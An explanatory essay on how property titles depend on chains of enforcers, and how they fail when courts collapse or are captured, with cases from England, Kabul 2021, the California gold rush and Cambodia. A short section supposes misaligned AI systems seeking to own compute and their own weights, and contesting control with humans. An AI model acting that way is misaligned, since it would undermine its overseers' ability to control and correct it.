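# What legal title is worth when courts collapse or are captured

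## Title, possession and the steps by which a court enforces a right

A person has legal title to a thing when a court or an official register recognises their right to it. Possession is actual control of the thing, with or without a right to it. Where courts work, the two mostly go together, though a tenant or a thief sometimes keeps what belongs to someone else. They separate on a far larger scale when a state falls apart, or when a revolution, an occupying army or a well-connected businessman takes over the offices that keep the registers and judge disputes. Lawyers, economists and historians have long asked what a title is worth in such conditions and, more recently, so have some people who think about artificial intelligence.

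### A warehouse that the tenant keeps

Suppose a woman owns a warehouse in England and lets it to a trading company. The company stops paying rent, ignores her letters and keeps using the building, though she still holds the title.

The owner's quickest remedy needs no court. A commercial lease usually lets the landlord end it early, or "forfeit" it, once the rent is late by a stated period. Most commercial landlords do this by sending an agent to enter the premises and change the locks, according to the *Guide to enforcement of possession orders*, which is based on the experience of The Sheriffs Office, a firm that sells enforcement services. That works if the building is empty. But if the company keeps staff inside day and night, nobody can change the locks without a fight, and the owner needs the enforcement chain, meaning the steps from a recorded right through judgment and order to the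 officers who carry the order out.

The process starts at HM Land Registry, the government office that records who owns land in England and Wales. Her entry there saves her from having to prove her ownership from old deeds, but only while the registry's clerks keep the entry accurate and reject forged transfers, and judges accept it as proof. The entry has no direct effect on the company.

Next she files a claim for possession. Court staff have to accept it and list it for a hearing. The company may well have an answer. A business tenant whose lease has run out can often demand a new one under the Landlord and Tenant Act 1954, and a tenant in arrears can ask to keep the lease by paying up. *Commercial eviction enforcement*, a guide for landlords by the law firm Witan Solicitors, warns that one wrongly served notice can undermine an otherwise strong case. The judge can decide the claim even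 if the company stays away.

The judge finds for the owner and orders the company to leave by a certain date. At this step the owner depends on the judge to decide by the law and the evidence, despite any bribes or threats from the other side. If the company leaves, the matter ends without a forced eviction. If it stays, the order has changed very little in practice. In the case of homes, according to Nockolds Solicitors' *Fact Sheet* (2021), a landlord who enters while the tenant is still in occupation commits a crime and owes damages, even after the date in the order has passed.

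The owner then goes back to court for a document that sends an officer to carry out the eviction. In the county court this is a warrant of possession, and the bailiff who acts on it works for the court service. In the High Court it is a writ of possession, and the claimant instructs an enforcement officer whom the High Court has approved, as Falcon Chambers, a group of property barristers, explain. The choice matters mainly for speed. Nockolds Solicitors described county court bailiffs with a very high workload and a backlog of evictions, and *Enforcement of possession orders by writs of possession in the High Court*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, describes the High Court route as usually quicker. However, a judge must normally give permission for the writ, and Tanfield Chambers' *Writs and warrants for possession* explains that everyone in actual possession must first have had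 enough notice to ask the court for relief. On either route, subject to some exceptions, *The Civil Procedure (Amendment No. 3) Rules 2020* (2020) require a notice of eviction at the premises at least 14 days beforehand. By this stage the owner has needed a second decision from the court, a clerk to issue the document, and an officer willing to act on it.

On the day, the officer arrives with a locksmith and finds twenty men behind the door. Shelter's *Enforcement of possession orders by county court possession warrants* notes that a bailiff may arrest anyone who assaults him, though only to bring that person before a court. One bailiff will not arrest twenty men, so the Courts Act 2003 obliges every constable to help a High Court enforcement officer who asks. Enforcement therefore depends in the end on police officers who come when called and outnumber the people inside. If the company breaks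 in again a week later, the owner needs the court's permission for a further warrant but does not have to start a new claim.

She gets her warehouse back without the company having to agree. She does need several other people to do their jobs, though none of them gains anything from her having the building. Each acts on a document issued at the step before, so the bailiff follows the warrant without checking who owns the warehouse. This is efficient, but it also lets whoever controls an early step direct the people at all the later ones.

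### The unpaid rent

The company still owes, say, £60,000 in rent. The owner's right to that money is a contract right, which holds only against the company that made the promise, whereas her title to the warehouse holds against everybody. Courts seldom make people do exactly what they promised. They usually turn the promise into a sum of money and then try to collect it.

One way to do that resembles the eviction. According to Registry Trust's *High Court Writs*, the creditor fills in a form and the court that gave the judgment stamps it. The creditor then sends the form, a draft writ and a fee to the Royal Courts of Justice in London, which returns the writ sealed. An enforcement officer can then take control of the company's goods and sell them.

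The other way needs no visit, because the court makes an order against the company's bank. An interim order obliges the bank to freeze enough of the account to cover the debt, and a final order obliges it to pay the creditor. Enforcement then depends on a bank employee blocking the balance instead of a bailiff getting into the warehouse, so the men inside cannot prevent it. The method reaches only money held by someone else who answers to the court. To seize cash in a safe, the creditor still needs the officer and the locksmith.

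### Collapse and capture

Enforcement can fail in two ways. When institutions collapse, courts, registers or police stop working, so nobody carries out orders. The owner may still have her certificate, and the register may still list her name, but no officer comes to enforce her right. When institutions are captured, they still work, but for whoever has taken control of them. For example, a clerk may register a company director as the owner of a warehouse that a woman bought. The judge relies on the register and rules for him, and a genuine bailiff and constables, with their papers in order, evict her.

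In *Evolution and Chaos in Property Rights Systems*, the legal scholar Fitzpatrick (2006) helps explain why either might happen. He asks why clear property rights so often fail to emerge in poorer countries even as land grows more valuable, focusing on who enforces them. Claimants can protect property themselves, rely on agreements and shared norms, or turn to a third party, usually the state. He argues that whether the state enforces rights depends on its legitimacy, its coercive capacity and its capture by interest groups. A state that has lost all coercive capacity is a case of collapse. The capture he describes is milder than full capture, which can mean that one party runs the entire system.

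Fitzpatrick also describes a condition in between. People with state titles rely on agencies too weak or too resented to keep local claimants out, while local claimants rely on their own rules, which often cannot keep outsiders out. Economists call the result open access, where many people use the land and nobody can exclude anybody. Both sides can claim a right under some set of rules, so people living through a collapse may not see it as lawlessness.

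### Barzel's economic rights and Hodgson's objection

Many economists would say that the owner's actual property right was weak for as long as the company occupied her warehouse. This idea comes mainly from Yoram Barzel of the University of Washington, who distinguished economic rights, a person's ability to enjoy a thing, from legal rights, which the state assigns to that person. Barzel wrote that people ultimately want economic rights and that legal rights are a means to them. *On the primacy of economic property rights*, by his co-author Allen (2022), defines an economic right as the "ability (in expected terms) to exercise a choice with respect to a thing".

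The words in brackets make a right a matter of degree, and Allen treats the probability that a person's choice will take effect as the strength of the right. For the warehouse, that probability depends on six links: register, claim, judgment, writ, officer and police. If each holds 99 times in 100, and they fail independently, the chain holds with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. At 90% a link the figure is 53%, and at 80% it is 26%. A little ordinary sloth and petty corruption at each link can thus ruin a title without any dramatic event. The links are not independent in a coup, since whoever seizes the justice ministry controls both the judge and the bailiff. If all six links always fail together, one time in ten, the chain holds 90% of the time instead of 53%, but when it fails the owner cannot get round a bad link by finding a better one.

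Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, points out that under this definition a thief who manages to keep stolen goods acquires a substantial property right in them. Barzel accepted this awkward consequence. Pietri (2015), in *"Property" or "possession"*, quotes him as saying that people own today the apples they intend to steal from a neighbour's tree tomorrow.

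Hodgson, an institutional economist, argues that this is just possession. A right, in his view, is a relation between people, in which others acknowledge a claim and a legal authority backs it. An exchange of property therefore involves at least three parties: the buyer, the seller and the state. He agrees with the historian Richard Pipes that "before the state there is only possession". His objections go beyond vocabulary. He argues that economists who treat law as merely a cost or a constraint lose sight of people who obey it because they think it legitimate. There are such people at every link of the warehouse chain. He also argues that control alone cannot explain secured lending. A bank will lend the owner money against the warehouse because, if she defaults, her title and the mortgage on it let the bank have the building sold.

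Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that both of his notions describe behaviour and that neither devalues property. He argued that neither kind of right is ever complete, because protecting and transferring things is costly. Pietri reports that Barzel also said secure legal rights increase the matching economic rights, and that people who hold an asset choose a suitable way to protect it, which may be to get a legal right. Barzel conceded that his "right" was not the law dictionary's and that Hodgson had won a semantic victory, but he called the victory Pyrrhic and thought it was too late to get economists to use other words. Allen (2015) also attributed most of the dispute to terminology.

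On lending, Pietri sides with Allen, who pointed out that Barzel's 1997 book already treats any asset as possible security for a loan. That seems incomplete, because a pawnbroker who keeps the watch needs no court, but a bank that leaves the borrower in the warehouse needs every step of court enforcement. Hodgson's rejoinder, *What Humpty Dumpty might have said about property rights* (2015), argues that changing a word's meaning can change the analysis, especially when economists talk to lawyers. Economists kept citing the exchange but seem not to have changed their vocabulary. Pietri (2026), in *Property versus possession, ten years on*, searched the abstracts of articles on property rights in 58 economics journals and found the word "possession" very rare, with no significant rise after 2015, though such a search can miss uses in the full text.

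Hodgson's terms are nevertheless better for describing wars and revolutions, when one family often lives in a house that another owns. From here on, "title" means the recognised right and "possession" means bare control, although lawyers also use "possession" for certain rights, such as a tenant's under a valid lease. The question to ask about any title is still Barzel's, namely how much it adds to the holder's chance of controlling the thing or getting money for it.

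### AI systems as owners

Hodgson complained that a definition based on control, such as Allen's, would apply equally to robots. He meant this as a fault, but some writers now propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts. Such rights would depend on the same clerks, judges, banks and police as the warehouse owner's. The proposals largely concern misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users do not want. Such a system might want to own compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run) and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Possessing the weights is useful even without title, because whoever has them can run a copy. The hard case is an AI contest, a struggle for control between rival AI systems or between AI systems and humans. In such a contest, the value of an AI's title to a data centre would depend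 on who was still willing to carry out a court's order, and for whom.

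## Why court orders are obeyed and how obedience stops

The bailiff who evicts the trading company and the constables he calls do not care who gets the warehouse. The obvious reason they turn up is that they are paid to and would lose their jobs if they refused. Some economists and political scientists argue instead that each officer enforces the order because he expects other officers, his superiors and the public to back it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a normal year, but the difference starts to matter when people doubt that the government will last.

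### The officer in Basu's game

Economists usually begin with a person deciding whether to break the law. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) illustrates this approach, which he later rejects, with the example of a mine. An entrepreneur expects revenue R from a mine that costs C. Parliament then bans mining, and inspectors catch offenders with probability p and fine them F. He will still dig if R − C − pF is above zero. Suppose the revenue is 100, the cost 60 and the fine 200. If inspectors catch one offender in four, he expects to lose 10 and won't dig, but if they catch one in ten, he expects to make 20 and will.

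Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, objects that p and F depend on what officials do. After parliament passes a law, somebody still has to go to the mine, and somebody else has to make the owner pay. The usual approach treats these officials as "robots who will automatically do what the law asks", a phrase of Basu's that Odorović (2020), a legal scholar in Belgrade, quotes in her review of his book. Basu argues that once officials count as players who make their own choices, a new law cannot change anyone's payoffs. It can only give people a shared expectation of what others will do, and so lead them to one of the outcomes that were already possible.

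His example has two citizens, who each cooperate or cheat, and an officer, who enforces or looks away. The numbers are their payoffs, with the officer's last.

| | Officer looks away | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| First cheats, second cooperates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both cheat | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. If both citizens cheat and the officer looks away, a citizen's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if they turned honest, and so would the officer's if they began to enforce. If both citizens cooperate and the officer enforces, a citizen's payoff would drop from 7 to 6 if they cheated, and the officer's would drop from 1 to 0 if they stopped enforcing. None of these payoffs depends on a statute. On Basu's account, when passing a statute works, it is because all three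 people then expect the second outcome.

The officer is the weak point in this argument. When one citizen cheats and the other does not, he gets 2 for looking away and only 1 for enforcing, so he prefers to enforce only when no one cheats. Odorović raises a version of this objection, arguing that if fear of a superior keeps him at his job, as Basu suggests, the payoff table should include the penalty for shirking. She adds that without a law the superior would have no reason to punish him for letting a speeding driver go, so the law must change payoffs after all.

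*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) describes an imaginary law that makes everyone pay 12.27% of their income in tax. If tax officials, judges and jailers all behaved as though that law existed, and punished any colleague who did not, people would pay the tax even if the law had never been passed. The paper also gives real cases. During the Second World War the US government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property, against a plain constitutional guarantee, and every court up to the Supreme Court went along with it. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there went on applying Mexican law for a long time, although it had lapsed. An officer can therefore fear his superiors whatever the statutes contain, and a valid title may not protect its holder, as it did not protect the Japanese Americans.

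### Who restrains the ruler

A ruler at the top of the enforcement chain has no superior to fear. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits only out of self-interest, and so only if enough citizens would resist together when he broke them. Coordination is difficult because he can rob one group and leave another alone, so the second group would have to take risks to protect someone else's property.

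In Fearon's model (*Self-Enforcing Democracy*, 2006), citizens can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but each one judges the government from private signals, such as how well he himself is doing. Even people who would all join a rebellion may not know that the others are ready.

Hadfield and Weingast complain that scholars usually assume either an authority able to punish or people who simply like to follow rules, without asking where these come from. Their own model needs neither. A seller deals with two buyers, and a boycott hurts him only if both join. A public institution with no power to force anybody rules on whether he has cheated. If it finds that he cheated the first buyer, the second joins the boycott even though she loses money by doing so and does not care about the first. Staying out would show that the boycotts had ended, and she would lose her own protection. Each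 boycott shows the others that enforcement continues, but one refusal is enough to end it.

### What pay can and cannot do

If pay and discipline keep officers at work, obedience should rise and fall with them fairly closely. Officers should drift away as wages fall into arrears and return soon after they are paid. If expectations about the state's future keep officers at work, a single piece of news could empty the police stations even if wages are still being paid, while an unpaid force might carry on for months because everyone assumes that the state will recover and pay what it owes.

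Some experimental evidence favours expectations. In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) manipulated participants' beliefs about their legal environment and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough to bring about the better outcome. This gives Basu some support, although participants in an experiment risk much less than a policeman with an armed group nearby.

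The two explanations can also be combined. Suppose an officer earns a wage w each month and would suffer a loss D if the force fell apart and left him exposed to the winners. He stays as long as he thinks the chance of that happening this month is below w/D. If D equals fifty months of his current pay, he leaves once he puts the chance above 2%. Doubling his wage raises the limit to 4%, which may make a real difference to how many officers stay in a quiet year but makes almost none in a week when the chance jumps from 1% to 60%.

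### One hundred officers

The officer's estimate depends largely on what the other officers are doing. Suppose each officer in a force of 100 has a threshold t and stays only if at least t others stay. The thresholds run from 0, for an officer who would stay alone, to 99, for one who stays only if everyone else does. At the start all 100 are at work, so each sees 99 colleagues, enough to meet even the highest threshold.

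Now suppose the officer with threshold 0 dies in a car accident. Each of the remaining 99 sees only 98 colleagues, so the officer with threshold 99 goes home. Each of the remaining 98 then sees 97, so the officer with threshold 98 goes home too. The officers leave one at a time until only the one with threshold 1 remains, and he leaves because he has no colleagues left.

If the two most nervous officers had thresholds of 97 instead of 98 and 99, the same accident would cause no further losses, because each remaining officer would still see 98 colleagues and nobody would need more than 97. The force could safely lose a second member, but a third loss would empty it if the three who left had the lowest thresholds.

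The effect also depends on which officer leaves. In the first force, losing the officer with threshold 99 has no effect on the others. If the officer with threshold 40 leaves, the force shrinks to exactly 40 officers. If the officer with threshold 0 leaves, who needed nobody else, all the others leave too.

Before the accident, an inspector could not have told the two forces apart, because both had 100 officers at work and carried out every order. An officer with a low threshold for running has good reason not to mention it. A warehouse owner who judges her title by how reliably bailiffs evicted people last year is therefore relying on a record that would look much the same whether the force was solid or would fail after a single resignation.

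Unlike the officers in the example, real officers guess from rumours what their colleagues will do, and their thresholds change with the news. Obedience can therefore collapse faster than in the example, because a public event lets everybody revise their guess within the same hour. The thresholds also depend on fear and loyalty to colleagues, which AI systems doing an officer's work might not have.

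### Kabul, August 2021

The Taliban took the first Afghan provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and held 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days. By 15 August, when the Taliban reached Kabul, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. These figures come from *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a study by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog on spending in Afghanistan, that draws on interviews with former Afghan and American officials.

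Many of the positions fell by negotiation. In May alone, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private talks with the Taliban. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban had put the average soldier into "survival mode" and made him open to offers. Police in Uruzgan province had changed sides earlier over a single appointment. After a powerful police commander there died in 2015, President Ashraf Ghani refused to give the job to the commander's brother, whom the tribal elders wanted, and nearly 200 security posts fell in the following months as police defected.

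Kabul still had defenders on 14 August. A former army chief presented a plan that needed two weeks to revive the lost corps commands and four more months to consolidate them. A squadron commander reached the city with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots. On the 15th the acting interior minister said that the army still controlled the city, according to RFE/RL's *Kabul Residents Brace Themselves As Taliban Militants Enter Afghan Capital*. President Ghani flew out of the country the same day, and the squadron commander told SIGAR that anyone who could fly an aircraft then left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. The Vibes' *Taliban seize Kabul as Afghan govt collapses* reported that thousands of police and other armed personnel abandoned their posts, uniforms and even weapons. The Taliban's spokesman said that the group was sending fighters into the city to prevent looting because the checkpoints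 were empty. This reason suited the Taliban, and the BBC (2021) had not confirmed the statement.

Some Afghan and American officials believe Kabul would not have fallen that day if Ghani had stayed. His flight does look like the loss of the officer the others were watching. But a president also gives orders, and pilots may leave simply because they have no orders. It is also unclear how many police had left before he did.

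In 2015 the Taliban captured the provincial capital of Kunduz, and the 215th Corps in Helmand collapsed. The rest of the army held, and the United States sent special forces and aircraft, and later returned Marines to Helmand. In 2021 the 215th was the last corps still fighting, and it stopped only when ordered to, two days after Ghani fled. The corps that gave way first in 2015 held out longest in 2021, so its steadiness could change. Across the army as a whole, the difference was that rescue had become less likely. SIGAR cites the view of Dipali Mukhopadhyay, an analyst of Afghan politics, that the presence of American troops, as a signal to the Afghan elite, appeared to matter as much to the government's survival as money.

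Military support had changed as well as expectations. The United States flew 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 and sharply cut them back after the agreement. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, and units complained that they were short of ammunition, food and water. An outpost without ammunition will surrender even if its men believe the next outpost will hold. Supply probably explains much of what happened in the countryside in early summer. It explains the last day in Kabul less well, because the helicopters and pilots were there on the 14th and the city's shortages cannot have grown much worse overnight.

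Pay does not settle the question. Afghan troops had counted on the United States to make their own government pay them, so when the Americans left, a soldier who doubted he would be paid was doubting what other people would do.

Enforcement across the country had not looked sound beforehand either. In 2014 the American general commanding the international force told the Senate that Afghan units would deteriorate once foreign troops left, and that only the pace was open to debate. The pace did surprise people. In Kabul, the university and the national legal training centre opened as usual on the morning of the 15th.

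### The courts, the land and the clinics

This last detail comes from an account in JURIST's *Afghanistan dispatches* (2021), written that night by a law student who also worked in a Kabul law office. It is one frightened person's report, and parts of it are rumour. He wrote that the courts were not active and that panic had stopped work in government offices and businesses. He also reported that the Taliban had opened the prisons, releasing 3,000 convicts in Herat, 1,000 in Balkh and an unknown number in Kabul. The releases cancelled the courts' sentences without any judge overturning them.

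He also described a run on the banks. The price of a dollar rose from about 82 afghanis to 100 in a day after members of parliament withdrew large sums and changed them into dollars as they fled. Ordinary depositors were queuing to do the same. Depositors are in much the same position as the 100 officers, since each can safely leave his money in the bank only if enough others do. A creditor with a court order against a debtor's account can collect only if the bank has money, so a bank run can stop her as completely as a missing bailiff can.

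The fall of the Afghan government on 15 August 2021 removed a legal protection that most landholders had never used. *Why Legal Titling Is Not an Economic Answer to Terrorism* (Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili, 2021) notes that Afghanistan had never completed a national cadastral survey, the map that shows who owns which plot. When the government offered titles, few people wanted them. Most distrusted the courts and officials, and held land by custom instead. Some officials even backed land grabs. The paper calls a title without a state behind it a "hollow promise".

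Some public functions continued under different people. The New Arab's *Taliban in control of Afghanistan, panic in Kabul* reported that Taliban fighters took over the checkpoints on the same day, and DW's *Taliban urged to allow safe passage out* (2021) reported that they were patrolling the capital by 19 August. An owner with an intruder in her house could again appeal to armed men, but those men did not answer to the old courts. Before 2021 the Taliban had also run their own land courts, which gained some trust among people who found the government's courts corrupt. Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili doubted that this trust would last now that the Taliban no longer had to compete for support.

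The new rulers seem to have understood that officials act on what they expect. They circulated a letter promising immunity to government employees, officers and soldiers, but the student had heard of people shot while carrying it. The letter protected its holder only if the fighters who saw it chose to honour it, and a court order has the same weakness.

The clinics fared better. In April 2023 SIGAR (2023) told a committee of Congress that the United States was still supporting Afghan hospitals and paying health workers' salaries, and that American aid overall had changed little since before the withdrawal. This is the best evidence from Afghanistan that pay keeps public services running, since the funding and the service both continued. But unlike a nurse treating a patient, a bailiff facing twenty men in a warehouse has to consider whether enough colleagues will back him up.

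## Property where no court works

Where no court can enforce title, whoever occupies a house usually keeps it. Strangers can see that a house is occupied, but to learn who owns it they need a register they trust. The occupant's task is also easier, because bolting a door takes less effort than breaking one down. Neither point explains why a larger group of strangers would leave the household alone. The usual explanation comes from biologists who studied why animals that hold a territory generally win against intruders.

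### The holder fights, the newcomer yields

In 1976 John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed such disputes with the hawk–dove game. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) sets out its payoffs. Suppose two people want a plot that is worth 4 to each. Each can fight or yield, and a person who fights and loses ends up 6 worse off. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning and so expects (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If neither fights, they share the plot.

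| One person's payoff | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | −1 | 4 |
| Yields | 0 | 2 |

Suppose people ignore who was there first. If everybody yielded, someone who fought would get 4 instead of 2, and if everybody fought, someone who yielded would get 0 instead of −1. So neither habit lasts. The population settles at a mix in which people choose to fight two times in three. Both choices then average 2/3, and both people choose to fight in four meetings out of nine.

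Now suppose that everyone fights when they hold the plot and yields when they are the newcomer. A person who is the holder half the time gets 4 as holder and 0 as newcomer, an average of 2, which is three times as much as before. Nobody can do better by behaving differently, because a newcomer who fights gets −1 instead of 0, and a holder who yields has to share and gets 2 instead of 4. The rule is therefore stable without a judge or police, as long as both people can see who holds the plot and expect each other to follow the rule.

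The same arithmetic would support the opposite rule, under which the newcomer fights and the holder gives way. Biologists have rarely seen it in nature, partly, they say, because two animals following it would swap places every time they met. A farmer under such a rule would have no reason to sow. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) applies the possession game to people, as the economist Robert Sugden had done earlier. Legal title plays no part in the game, so a man who took a plot from its owner last month counts as the holder.

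### What breaks the rule

The rule depends on both people agreeing about who the holder is. Suppose a family flees a war, another family moves into the house, and the first comes home. Both families think they are the holder, so both follow the rule and fight. If this happens in a share u of all meetings, the average payoff falls from 2 to 2 − 3u, and once u reaches 4/9, people are no better off than they were without any rule. Even then, they may have no reason to drop it, because a person who believes he is the holder does better by fighting as long as he puts the chance that the other believes the same below two thirds.

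Newcomers also stop yielding if the plot is valuable enough. If it is worth 8 instead of 4, a newcomer expects (8 − 6)/2 = 1 from fighting an equal and nothing from yielding.

A newcomer who is much stronger than the holder can expect to gain by fighting for the land. If winning is worth 4 and losing is worth −6, a newcomer who wins with probability q expects 4q − 6(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 60%. At 90% he expects 3, while a holder who resists expects −5 and does better to leave. An armed band can therefore take one farm after another with hardly a shot, so a low number of killings does not prove that possession is secure.

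Grafen found a further weakness. The cost of losing a fight is the difference between what the loser has left and what he would have had if he had walked away. If everyone respects possession and there are no vacant plots, a newcomer who walks away has almost no prospects, so he has little to lose by fighting. If his cost is 1 instead of 6, he expects (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 from a fight. Grafen calls this the desperado effect, in which general respect for possession produces individuals with no reason to respect it. It applies where territories last, animals cannot breed without one, and vacancies are rare. It does not apply to the speckled wood butterfly, which occupies patches of sunlight that appear and vanish within hours. Grafen wrote about animals, and a landless man can at least work for wages. Still, by the same reasoning, people may respect possession more readily while they have somewhere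 else to go.

### Gold claims in California

*The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck 1977) studies how people allocate land without a government. In the early months of the rush, people could go elsewhere. A carpenter found gold on 24 January 1848, nine days before the peace treaty that ended the war with Mexico. In February the American military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land and put nothing in their place. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land. The army could not have evicted them, because soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted for the diggings. The number of soldiers fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 during 1848, partly because Mason discharged some.

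The carpenter worked for John Sutter, a rancher who was building a sawmill at the spot. Sutter asked Mason for rights to the land, and Mason refused. Sutter then relied on a contract with the local Indians and demanded up to half of the gold that miners found. The miners paid him something at first. He later lowered his demand to a third, and gave up when a party from Oregon refused to pay in the summer of 1848.

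By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 people were mining across about 10,000 square miles of California. Umbeck found no contract from that year that gave anyone exclusive rights to a plot. Nearly every miner carried a gun, yet Mason reported very little crime. Umbeck argues that this was because moving to a new discovery was easier than fighting over an old one. In 1849, almost 40,000 people landed at San Francisco, and the miners began to divide the land.

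Umbeck predicted that people would agree on exclusive rights only once the land was valuable enough to cover the expense of negotiating and guarding them. He collected nearly 200 original contracts made by miners in the California gold rush. Typically a camp called a meeting, elected a chairman and fixed the size of a claim. At Jackass Gulch a miner could occupy at most 100 feet square, and a jury of five settled disputes. A miner who stayed away for five days without a good excuse lost his claim if there was enough water to work it. If a miner kept the rules, the others would help him against "jumpers" who tried to take his claim. One man's notice claimed fifty feet of a gulch under the district's law, "backed up by shotgun amendments".

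The miners adopted all of these contracts by majority vote. Umbeck attributes this to force. If all miners were about equally good at shooting, the larger side would win a battle, so a vote would give the same result without the deaths. On one river bar, the men without claims far outnumbered the men with claims, called a meeting, and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The holders gave in.

If Umbeck is right about force, no miner would accept a plot worth much less than he could take by fighting, so claims should be larger where the ground is poorer. The 1856 rules of the Kelsey district partly fit this. They allowed 150 by 60 feet of ground that others had already worked, but only 100 by 50 feet in a newly discovered ravine. They also allowed 100 by 100 feet of new hill ground, the largest area of the three. That could still fit if hill ground yielded less gold per square foot, but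 the rules alone don't show whether it did.

Umbeck also argues that the contracts created real property. Miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might not pay for years, and some claims sold for thousands. Congress offered full federal title in 1866, but only four claims had it by 1867, and the total gold yield hardly changed, from $17.1 million in 1866 to $18.3 million in 1867. For people whose neighbours already protected their possession, an official title apparently added too little to justify the fee and the survey. From 1851, however, a state law let judges decide mining cases by the miners' own customs, so only the first two or three years show what happens without any court.

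Other scholars doubt that the claims were secure. Clay and Wright (2005), in *Order Without Law?*, point out that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of holders. They describe a race for a small number of rich deposits, with chronic insecurity and litigation. McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, thinks the claims of 1848 and 1849 were barely more than rights of use, although she agrees that the miners were remarkably law-abiding and that jumpers also followed strict rules. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, think the system collapsed as the number of miners grew, because each miner could leave the guarding of other people's claims to someone else.

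These criticisms weaken Umbeck's conclusion about property more than they weaken the possession game. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004) tests Sugden's theory against eyewitness accounts. It concludes that order rested on a reasonable prediction that other holders would defend their rights under the local code, not on norms. Miners who took disputes to arbitrators accepted the decisions without enforcement.

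People do not always agree on property rights when a resource becomes more valuable. Boyce and Bruner mention Nigeria, where the discovery of oil led to more conflict, not clearer rights. The miners largely avoided the rivalry between state titles and local claims that Fitzpatrick blames for open access, because the government chose not to enforce its own rights.

### Afghan customary deeds

Afghan villagers also rely on their neighbours, but they use written deeds. In *Land, the State, and War*, Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili report that more than nine in ten rural households in their nationally representative survey had customary deeds. These deeds specify who owns a piece of land, and people in the community widely respect them. Families take disputes to a council, called a shura or jirga, or to a village representative, the malik. Despite the billions spent on building a state, Afghans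 trusted these customary bodies more than any other source of governance. The researchers had expected villagers to manage land conflicts fairly well, but they had not expected private ownership to be so common.

A customary deed works without a court because the people who must act on it live nearby and already accept it. This reliance on neighbors also limits the deed, since most of the communities have only a few hundred people, and Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili acknowledge that state officials and local strongmen can often prey on them. The survey is good evidence of what documents households had and whom they trusted, but weaker evidence of how often a family with a deed kept its land when an armed man wanted it.

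Distrust of the state kept most Afghans from taking up government titles. Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili attribute this distrust less to the state's weakness than to the lack of limits on its power. The government was highly centralised and faced few checks, so a family that registered its land would have been trusting officials it feared. The two researchers concluded that no land reform might be better than reform run by such a state. The projects that worked best helped villagers document their own ownership, some without involving the government at all.

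### Cambodia and Khartoum

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, abolished private ownership and destroyed the land records. After their fall people settled where they could. The 2001 Land Law ruled out any claim to ownership from before 1979, so a family with a deed from 1970 could no longer use it in court. People who had held land openly and peacefully for some years could apply for title. A reasonable defence of the law is that reviving the old claims would have put the homes of a large part of the population in doubt, but the law also rewarded whoever had been quickest or best connected in the scramble for land.

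In terms of the possession game, the law kept the people who held land in the 1980s and 1990s in place and gave them a path to title. In *Fragmented Property Systems* (2016), Fitzpatrick draws on case studies including Cambodia, East Timor and Kenya to argue that a new legal system takes over only if a critical mass of people begin to rely on it. In some countries, as many as 80% of households with legal rights to land transfer it through local channels, although the law requires them to register the sale. When most sales go unregistered, the register soon lists people who have already sold their land.

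Possession and title can separate even where courts still function. Fitzpatrick estimates that almost a billion people live in urban settlements on land that others legally own. He cites a survey in Bandung, Indonesia, in which 76.4% of the residents who described their own landholding as illegal thought there was no possibility that the government would evict them. Some pointed to their long occupation, and others (47.2%) to documents such as utility bills, land tax receipts and letters from local officials. These documents are not titles, but each is some evidence that the authorities know about the household and have left it there.

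War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group whose fighters occupied and looted homes across Khartoum. The army retook the capital in 2025, and residents began to return. An owner whose house is empty can move back in, and even a perfect land register would not help her much on the first day. If another displaced family is living there, both sides may feel that they are the holder, and she needs neighbours or officials who will accept her account. Looted goods are harder to recover, because the thief can sell them in another city and the owner may never find out who has them.

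### The Hobbesian case and the predatory state

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that without a common power to keep people in awe there would be no industry, because nobody could be sure of keeping what they produced. Gonzalez models a version of this argument in *The use of coercion in society*. Each person divides their time between producing, guarding their own output and grabbing other people's. Let k be the effectiveness of guarding relative to grabbing, and let m, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly extra effort at either one shifts the outcome. Everyone then spends a share (k + 1)/(k + 1 + 2m) of their time producing. If k and m are both 1, people spend half their time producing, a quarter guarding and a quarter grabbing. If guarding is three times as effective as grabbing and m is still 1, they spend two thirds of their time producing.

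Better land or tools do not change these shares, because they raise the return to stealing as much as the return to working. Everyone would be richer if nobody guarded or stole, but no one can make a binding promise not to.

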